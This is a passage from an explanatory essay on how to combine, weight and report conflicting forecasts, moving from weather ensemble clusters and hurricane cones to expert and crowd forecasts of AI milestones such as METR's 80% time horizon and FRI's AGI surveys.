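Aversion to conflicting information also depends on whether people can compare it directly with an alternative. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated conflicting and vague probabilities alike when choosing between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They strongly avoided conflict only when they chose directly between two otherwise identical gambles. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe a similar design with a certain $5 and uncertain prizes of up to $120. Readers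 of a weather forecast normally see only one version, so direct comparisons may exaggerate how much they would mind the clusters. But in their first study, Benjamin and Budescu also found the drop in confidence when they analysed only the first pair of forecasts each student saw.

In two experiments, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012, *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*) found that people may also react differently to conflict when a source sounds certain. Probabilities within a scenario are often close to 0% or 100%, as they were for the cold front, so a forecaster who publishes them should make clear that each applies only if that scenario occurs.

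### Averaging numbers and counting words

Readers often see several forecasts of the same event, from a national centre, a local office and a phone app. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts: 60% and 60% Is 60%, but Likely and Likely Is Very Likely*, tested how people combine such forecasts in eight studies with 7,334 participants. People usually averaged numeric forecasts, but they were more likely to treat each verbal forecast as extra evidence and become more certain than any adviser. The effect appeared for real and hypothetical events, whether people saw the forecasts together or one after another, and it influenced consumer decisions.

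*Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) describes a task in which two advisers forecast whether a stock would rise. If both gave it a 60 to 69% chance, most people kept that range. If both called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or "very likely". If both called it "rather unlikely", people shifted toward "quite unlikely".

Neither way of combining forecasts is always right. As in the earlier rain example, greater certainty is justified only when the forecasters have independent evidence. Readers go wrong when they choose a rule based on whether the forecasts are given in words or numbers. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* notes that the researchers tested several explanations for the effect and found no strong support for any one.

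Clustered forecasts can easily create this problem. A WPC forecaster and a local office may both call an early front "likely" after looking at the same hundred members. Readers who see both messages may become more confident, although the second adds no evidence. Giving percentages should reduce this effect. Stating that both forecasts use the same ensemble also helps, since Strueder and Windschitl found that people can account for whether advisers are independent when the task draws attention to it.

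### Trust in forecasters who admit uncertainty

In the road-salting game, students given probabilities trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only a temperature, at least among those who saw the accurate forecasts first. This is evidence against the worry forecasters sometimes have that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust. A forecast of 35°F alone looks wrong when the road freezes, but a 20% chance of freezing does not.

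Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range around a published statistic lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, so its participants were reading real news, but they had no decision to make. The statistics were also estimates of existing facts, and people may expect more certainty about those than about next week's weather.

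In a 2018 study of forecasts, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, people more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. Like van der Bles's result, this suggests that people object less to uncertainty than to vague doubt. A forecaster should therefore lose less trust by saying "there is a 60% chance that the front arrives early" than by saying "the timing of the front is uncertain".

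Errors are a clearer threat to trust. The students who saw large errors first gave the later, more accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 2.4, while those who saw the accurate forecasts first gave them 2.9. A forecaster who ignores a shift in the ensemble to stay consistent with yesterday's forecast may look steadier, but risks a larger error that readers will remember.

### Cones, tracks and scenarios

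Hurricane maps are the closest comparison to maps of clusters. The cone shows where the centre of the storm may travel, and it widens because the forecast becomes less certain. Forecasters can instead draw a set of possible tracks, one for each ensemble member. Lace Padilla and co-workers compared the two in 2017 and found that people could misread the widening cone as a growing storm. The tracks gave people a better idea of which areas were more likely to be hit.

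Tracks caused a different mistake. People judging the danger at one location could give too much weight to a single track that happened to pass through it. ECMWF's cluster maps could have the same effect because they show one central member for each scenario. A town under the storm on one map may seem certain to be hit in that scenario, and a town 50 kilometres away may seem safe, even though the storm is elsewhere in other members of the cluster. Shading the area that the cluster's members cover might help, but readers could then make the same mistake as with the cone.

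*A Million Dollar Forecast Communication?* (Billings, 2018) compared ways to express uncertainty to people who trade weather derivatives, contracts that companies use to hedge their weather risk. It included forecasts with two possible weather regimes, which resemble a pair of clusters. The study concerns the value of the information to traders, not whether the public understands two regimes. WPC's 2026 test used weighted clusters, but it included only forecasters, not readers.

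A direct test could use the road-salting game. Participants would all receive forecasts from the same ensembles, presented as a mean, a single range, two scenarios without weights, or two scenarios with weights. Half of the ensembles would have two real peaks and half only one. Researchers could measure whether participants salt at the right times, whether they expect the unlikely temperature between the two peaks, and how much they trust the forecaster after a scenario with a 20% weight comes true.

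## Grouping and weighting expert forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress often predict different things, even when they seem to be predicting the same event, whereas the members of a weather ensemble all forecast the same quantity for the same place and time. The predicted dates range from 2027 to the next century. Sorting the forecasters into an early and a late cluster and counting the people in each would treat their forecasts as if they were all about the same event.

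### Different dates for different targets

Four groups publish much-quoted dates for different AI milestones. The AI Futures Project, a small team known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks about "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

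The latest dates for the last group come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder as mid-2028. By August, the project's forecasters' dates were only slightly earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to a harder target, an AI that can replace researchers as well as programmers.

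| Forecasters | Target | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI: one system that passes a fixed set of tests | September 2027 | None |
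| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI: harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2047 | Arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |
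| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence: does every task unaided, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour: for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply | 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

The last two rows show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts asked some participants about every task and others about every occupation. The medians are 69 years apart, even though an AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably fill every job. A gap of that size can therefore arise without any real disagreement about technology.

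The gap of about three years between the two Metaculus dates is easier to understand, because one question is harder to satisfy. According to Longterm Wiki, the harder question requires passing a difficult Turing test, high scores in academic subjects and coding, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. FRI's definition leaves out physical work, so it is easier than the harder Metaculus question in that respect, but harder in others.

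Metaculus forecasters also disagree about whether weakly general AI has already arrived. In late October, they placed a quarter of their probability for its arrival before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Under the rules in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the event counts from the day someone publicly describes the system, even if judges rule on it later, so forecasters can assign probability to past dates.

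The condition attached to FRI's date matters too. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This treats the group's medians as one person's answers, so it is approximate.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. A panellist might expect AGI in 2040 but expect colleagues to dispute it until 2045. According to a discussion of FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error over a question of this type.

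Differences in definition do not explain the whole range of dates. The November update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher standard than FRI's 90th percentile. The typical FRI expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% of 25%). The forecasters with the higher standard have the earlier date, so they must disagree with the FRI experts about something besides definitions. Part of the gap may come from timing, because new evidence appeared in the six months after FRI's survey closed in May.

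### Why a head count is not a probability

A count of ensemble members has some meaning because a weather centre creates them by a known procedure, but no such procedure selects AI forecasters. People choose whether to answer a Metaculus question, and some join a forecasting project because they already believe that AI is moving fast. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded to its survey at similar rates, which reduces the concern that those who replied differed from those who didn't, but published AI researchers may still not have been the right people to ask.

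Suppose five of ten forecasters expect AGI before 2035. If the organiser invites ten more from a group that formed to warn about rapid progress, and all ten also expect AGI before 2035, the share rises from 50% to 75% even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Forecasters also rely on the same evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

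Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest reason they all moved their forecasts to 2027. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it also moved many other people's forecasts, although he had already expected something similar. If METR's estimate is too high, these forecasts will all be too early. The report covers one company, some of its evidence comes from informal staff polls, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings.

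The November update used several methods, which seem to support one another:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
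| Simulate many futures and keep those that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods rely on the same few measurements, many of them from Anthropic, and the authors chose the methods' settings. In August, when three methods for predicting when the automated coder would arrive agreed closely, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

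Forecasters also influence one another directly. For the August update, Kokotajlo had to estimate how long AI's boost to programmers takes to double. Anthropic's staff surveys, with a correction, suggested about 3.5 months. He chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Eli Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In the online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter first placed his medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided he was close to Lifland. Listening to informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes agreement among forecasters less informative. As with correlated ensemble members, a hundred such forecasters may provide only as much information as a few independent ones, and the correlation between them is unknown.

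Experts also differ from ensemble members in that they can be unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation in FRI's forecasts comes from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If disagreement is half the variance, its standard deviation is √0.5, or about 71%, of the total standard deviation. A chart that shows only each expert's best guess therefore makes the future look more certain than the experts think it is.

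### Equal weights, track records or none

With equal weights, nobody has to judge which forecasters are better. Unequal weights gained little even in the Portland temperature test, where the forecasters had a year of results to learn from. But the organiser still has to decide whether to weight groups or people equally. FRI asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Averaging the three medians gives 2032, and leaving out the public gives 2029. Counting every person equally would pull the date toward 2037, since the panel has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters.

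Weights based on track records should do better in principle, because some people forecast better than others. A simple rule multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened:

new w_g = w_g p_g / Σ_h w_h p_h

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. If the two groups began with equal weights, updating on this result would give the experts 79% of the weight and the superforecasters 21%. That is a large change to base on one event that both groups thought very unlikely. Still, the result suggests that superforecasters' success in forecasting world politics may not carry over to AI.

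The same forecasters can overestimate the pace of progress in one forecast and underestimate it in another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with later measurements and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In August, however, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November. No single correction to their dates would have fixed both errors.

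Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) also describes a forecast that was too slow. In January she expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks about 24 hours long. Within two months a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even this result was hard to score.

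Someone could also publish the groups' forecasts without weights. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of forecaster and concludes that each has different weaknesses and none is especially reliable. It also concludes that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. Leaving out weights avoids an arbitrary choice, but readers may assume the weights are equal, as they may with weather scenarios.

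Weighting clearly described groups equally is the most defensible default, as long as the result is presented as a summary of opinion. Track records could justify different weights once enough similar questions have been scored. Weighting groups by headcount is the hardest to defend, because a group's size depends mostly on whom the organiser invited.

### Occupations, dates and reasons

FRI groups its panel mainly by type of respondent (experts, superforecasters and the public) and reports a median for each. Like separate averages for the European, American and Canadian weather centres, these medians can hide clusters of similar forecasts that include members of more than one group.

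FRI's question about AI's impact by 2040 shows how group averages can hide disagreement within each group. On its scale, level 7 is the "technology of the decade", level 8 that of the century and level 9 that of the millennium. In spring 2026, experts on average gave 35% to level 8 and 24% to level 9, almost the same as superforecasters' 34% and 23%. But among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, only 53% of experts and 43% of superforecasters considered level 8 the most likely. An expert who favoured level 9 probably had more in common with a superforecaster who also favoured it than with an expert who favoured level 7.

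Software can always divide a list of forecast dates into early and late groups, even if the dates have a single peak. Grouping people by date can also put together two who give the same date for different reasons, or separate two whose dates differ because only one expects governments to slow AI down.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two clusters in their answers, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. In a 2024 adversarial collaboration, FRI asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to examine each other's arguments. The worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither median changed much.

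Both studies concern risk more than capability. In FRI's project, both the worried and the sceptical participants tended to think that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. FRI recruited them for their opposing views, so the project can't show that experts in general fall into two camps.

For forecasts of capability, a more useful division is whether people expect progress on tasks that software can mark automatically to carry over to work that needs judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks alone:

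| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The October figures are well below the benchmark result Cotra describes, in which a model released early in the year completed about half of 12-hour tasks. Someone expecting fast progress could reply that success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. The two sides accept the same numbers but disagree about how the gap between benchmark results and practical performance will change.

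Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes early tests by METR. AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Readers can therefore see from groups based on reasons what evidence would favour one side, much as forecasters learned from sensitivity analysis to watch a trough south of Alaska. These groups take more work to form, because FRI's panellists had written 1.7 million words of explanation by 2025, and a researcher would have to decide which reasons matter and where to put people who give several. The researcher could then compare the dates given by each group. If the dates don't differ between groups, the chosen reasons probably don't drive the forecasts.

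### The 80% time horizon

One of FRI's questions has already produced a result that can be compared with the forecasts. It concerns the 80% time horizon, a measure defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

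P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives that model an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which corresponds to b = 0.58. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's tasks are also neater than most real work, and the people timed on them don't know the project. An 80% horizon of three hours is therefore closer to what a new contractor could do in three hours than to what an experienced employee could.

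Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

The table compares the forecasts for the end of 2026 with the eight-hour forecasts from the same survey. The doubling times are calculated from the medians, with each eight-hour date taken as the middle of the forecast year.

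| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies for 2026 | Year of an eight-hour horizon | Doubling time this implies after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

The three groups agreed closely about 2026, and the result reached the range of their medians with more than seven months left. They probably agreed because they shared a starting point. All of them knew the 1.5-hour baseline, and their medians match the trend from 2019 to 2025, when METR's 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. The more recent rate was about one doubling every four months, which would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year. If all three groups extended the same trend, their forecasts together provide little more evidence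 than one of them alone.

The result is also weak evidence about which group forecasts best. The groups' medians were within half an hour of one another, so almost any outcome would have given them similar scores and left their weights nearly unchanged under the updating rule. The survey also partly tested knowledge of current events, because the Mythos preview dates from 7 April, before the survey opened. Panellists who had followed the news could guess that a higher measurement was coming, and those who answered in the last three days could look up the measurement itself.

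The groups' disagreement is visible in the eight-hour forecasts but not in the 2026 forecasts. All three groups expected progress to slow after 2026, but the public's implied doubling time is six times as long as the superforecasters'. These doubling times are only a rough guide, because the medians of the two questions may come from different people. ECMWF's three clusters of February 2011 also started out alike and then separated.

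The highest 80% horizon for 2026 is not yet settled. In mid-August, the newest model on METR's list was Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The final figure can't be below 3 hours 6 minutes unless METR revises that measurement, and it has made corrections before.

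A change of tasks could also change the scale people used for their forecasts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version used for FRI's question took eight hours or more. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data for 26 AI models, also on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress, and the older trend is a weaker guide to longer tasks than it appears.

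### Too few results to learn from

A weather centre that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can adjust its cluster weights using 365 results a year for each town. A forecast of AGI in 2050 will produce one result, and people may still argue about whether AGI has arrived. FRI planned to run its panel for three years, so even monthly surveys would give 36 rounds, and events in neighbouring months are closely related.

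Forecasters revise their forecasts before anyone can score them, so a scorer would have to decide which version to use. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and by November he expected a more capable system in 2027.

Some forecasts may never be scored. The AI Futures forecasters now predict what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, advances that arrive later than forecast won't show that the forecasters were wrong. A slowdown is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary one in 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The forecasters themselves want an industry-wide pause. Unlike weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, AI forecasts might also lead companies to change course.

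The AI Futures model comes closest to a real ensemble, because it simulates many possible futures from different assumptions. In November its developers kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, much as a weather forecaster might drop members that disagree with the latest observations. But fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's simulations had shown such a large speed-up, so the new median of February 2027 comes from the model's extreme cases. When the developers also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates became later. A weather centre could check within days whether this kind of filtering improves its forecasts. For AI, the nearest substitute is a series of short-range questions, such as the 80% time horizon, and nobody yet knows whether people who do well on those are better at predicting AGI.

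## Reporting disagreement about AI progress

Suppose two panels of a hundred forecasters each give an average 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In one panel everyone says 50%, while in the other half say 10% and half say 90%. The first panel is unsure, and the second is split between two confident camps. A reader who sees only "50% by 2047" can't tell which panel it came from. Publishers of AI forecasts differ in how much of this disagreement they show.

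### What readers can recover

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each researcher gave three points on a curve, such as the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90%. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's answers and published the average of the curves. This average is a linear pool with equal weights, and it would have the same value in 2047 for both imaginary panels.

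A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds a shaded band covering the middle half of the individual curves. In 2047, the band would have no width for the first panel and would run from 10% to 90% for the second.

The average also depends heavily on wording. The date for every task and the date for every occupation are 69 years apart. Some respondents gave the year that matches a given probability, while others gave the probability by a given year, and the second format tends to produce later dates. The reanalysis combines the task and occupation answers into one estimate, partly because people had quoted the task date far more often. This makes selective quotation harder, but a reader who sees only the combined date can't tell how much the wording mattered. Publishing all three dates would avoid both problems.

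Reporters should repeat the survey's instructions too. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told participants to consider what machines could do rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. A report that says "AI will replace all workers by 2047" leaves out both conditions.

Metaculus shows one community distribution for each date question, so readers can look up the chance that an event happens before any given year but not how far individual forecasters differ. For yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. A median is unstable when a panel is split. If 51 people say 10% and 49 say 90%, the median is 10%, but it jumps to 90% if two of the 51 switch to 90%.

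FRI publishes more of the disagreement, often including the quartiles of its experts' answers. For example, Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. The quartiles show that opinions vary widely, but not whether they form separate clusters.

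This spread shows only how much the experts' answers differ, though readers may mistake it for a range of likely outcomes. FRI warns that the bands on its charts are not confidence intervals. Each expert is also unsure of their own forecast. The median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, but the median expert saw a one-in-four chance of a figure below 9%. FRI combines disagreement and personal uncertainty in "pooled distributions", which describe the forecast of the average expert.

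Short summaries can lose this detail. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that an FRI blog post about when AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest here.

FRI also describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asks how likely each is. It publishes the average probabilities because they add up to 100%, while medians may not. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios, and the public's medians were 30%, 45% and 19%, which add up to 94%.

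These percentages can look like probabilities when they are something else. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20%. The expected share is

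0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This expert should answer 36% despite believing 23%. FRI corrected its wording after the criticism, but nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The AI Futures Project publishes separate forecasts by named people, with their reasons. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead's forecast from the project's model was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model's forecast, and he now thinks his later date was better than that model's.

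Readers can therefore separate the model's output from each person's judgement and revise a forecast if one of the reasons turns out to be wrong. They can't learn how common these views are, because three colleagues aren't a representative sample of the field.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, describes a range of paths for AI progress instead of one date. A range helps planners prepare for different outcomes. But if the paths have no probabilities, readers may assume that all are equally likely or that the middle one is the forecast. Anyone who quotes such a range should state whether it came with probabilities.

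### Two reports of the same forecast

FRI's question about eight-hour software tasks suits a comparison because all three groups forecast the same target. A careless summary might read:

> Forecasters expect AI to do a full day's work by 2032.

The year is the average of the three groups' medians, and none of the groups gave that year. Counting every panellist equally would give about 2035 instead. "A full day's work" could mean work in any job, but the question covers only software tasks and allows the AI to fail at one in five. "Expect" is also too strong a word for an event given even odds.

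A better version needs a paragraph:

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster saw an even chance by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Reaching this target would not mean that AI could do most jobs. The summary of results doesn't show how much people within each group disagreed. All three groups expected models to manage tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, so they differ about how fast progress will continue after that. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Results from several models in 2027 and 2028 should help show which group is closest.

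This version explains where the forecasts separate but not why people expect different speeds. The reasons would have to come from the panellists' written explanations, and a writer who only has the medians shouldn't guess at them. The medians leave other questions open too:

| Question | Why the medians can't answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the experts form an early and a late camp? | The median is 2030 if everyone says 2030, and also if the answers are spread evenly on either side |
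| How sure is each expert? | An even chance by 2030 fits someone who expects 2029 to 2031 and someone who allows for anything from 2027 to 2060 |
| What chance does the median expert give for 2028? | It could be anything up to 50% |
| Do the people who expected little progress in 2026 also give late dates? | The two medians may come from different people |
| Could it never happen? | The median expert could give this a chance of almost half |

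The evidence that would separate the groups is easier to work out. If the 80% time horizon doubles steadily between each group's median for the end of 2026 and its date for eight hours, the groups' paths are:

| Group | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.1 hours | 8.0 hours |

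At the end of 2027, the highest path is less than twice the lowest, but METR's estimate for a single model can be uncertain by a much larger factor. The discussion of *How to game the METR plot* gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. One measurement in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence for or against any of the three paths unless it fell far outside all of them.

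If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from the 3.1 hours that METR published in May, it would pass eight hours in less than six months. All three medians imply a much slower pace. One reason to expect a pause is that Mythos Preview, the model METR measured, may have been ahead of the trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated how fast AI was speeding up programmers.

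### When the benchmark runs out first

METR's tasks may stop giving clear results before anyone can settle the question. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would succeed half the time at 40-hour tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5's wider gap, it would succeed half the time at 86-hour tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version FRI used took eight hours or more.

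METR runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on one task but don't add new tasks. If the 31 long tasks are independent, a measured success rate near 80% has a standard error of about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 31) = 7 percentage points

A model with a true success rate of 80% could easily score 73%. METR's fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces this error only if the curve has the right shape for long tasks.

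Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the benchmark can give only a minimum estimate of its ability, so reports should say "at least". Adding longer tasks would raise the limit of what the benchmark can measure but could also change the scale. METR could check this by testing the same models on the old and new tasks, and reports should give both results.

A late measurement can cause a similar problem. METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it. It added Mythos Preview's result a month after the model appeared. A report should therefore distinguish between "no model has done this" and "METR has not measured a model that has".

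A benchmark also stops helping people choose between forecasts once models get close to its limit. In forecasts about faster AI progress collected by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Many already expected models to reach the benchmark's limit by 2027. They would have learned more from AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

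### Objections to reporting by group

Placing a poorly supported view beside better-supported ones can make them all look equally credible. The public's date of 2037, for example, implies far slower progress after 2026 than METR has measured since 2019. A report should print this comparison next to the date, so readers can ask what would cause such a slowdown. 80,000 Hours similarly describes the weaknesses of each type of forecaster.

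For a technical question, the writer could also give the public's answer separately from the experts', but should decide whether to do so before seeing the answers. Otherwise the writer could too easily leave out a group because its date looks wrong.

Listing groups may also exaggerate the differences between them. Karger and colleagues found that the groups in their economic survey differed less than people within each group did. In FRI's early surveys, a randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Quartiles beside each median would show how much the groups overlap.

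Another objection is that some decisions need one number. Suppose a software company must decide whether to retrain its staff before the end of 2030. It needs the chance that AI will reach the eight-hour target by then, which an average of three dates doesn't give. The medians do set limits, though. The median expert's chance is 50%, the median superforecaster's is between 50 and 100%, and the median member of the public's is between 0 and 50%. With equal weights for the groups, the average is at least

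(50 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 33%

and at most

(50 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 67%

If the company trusts the equal weights and retraining is worthwhile at any chance above 25%, it can go ahead with it. If retraining is worthwhile only above 50%, the company needs the full distributions. A report can therefore give one number, as long as it also gives the weights and each group's figure.

Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail can only lower its probability. If a scenario makes five independent claims, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all five come true is about 17%. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario covers research, novels, office work and robots that can help in any home or factory. They asked respondents which scenario fitted best on balance, so someone could choose the rapid scenario without believing every detail. Their results therefore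 can't give the probability of having such robots by 2030.

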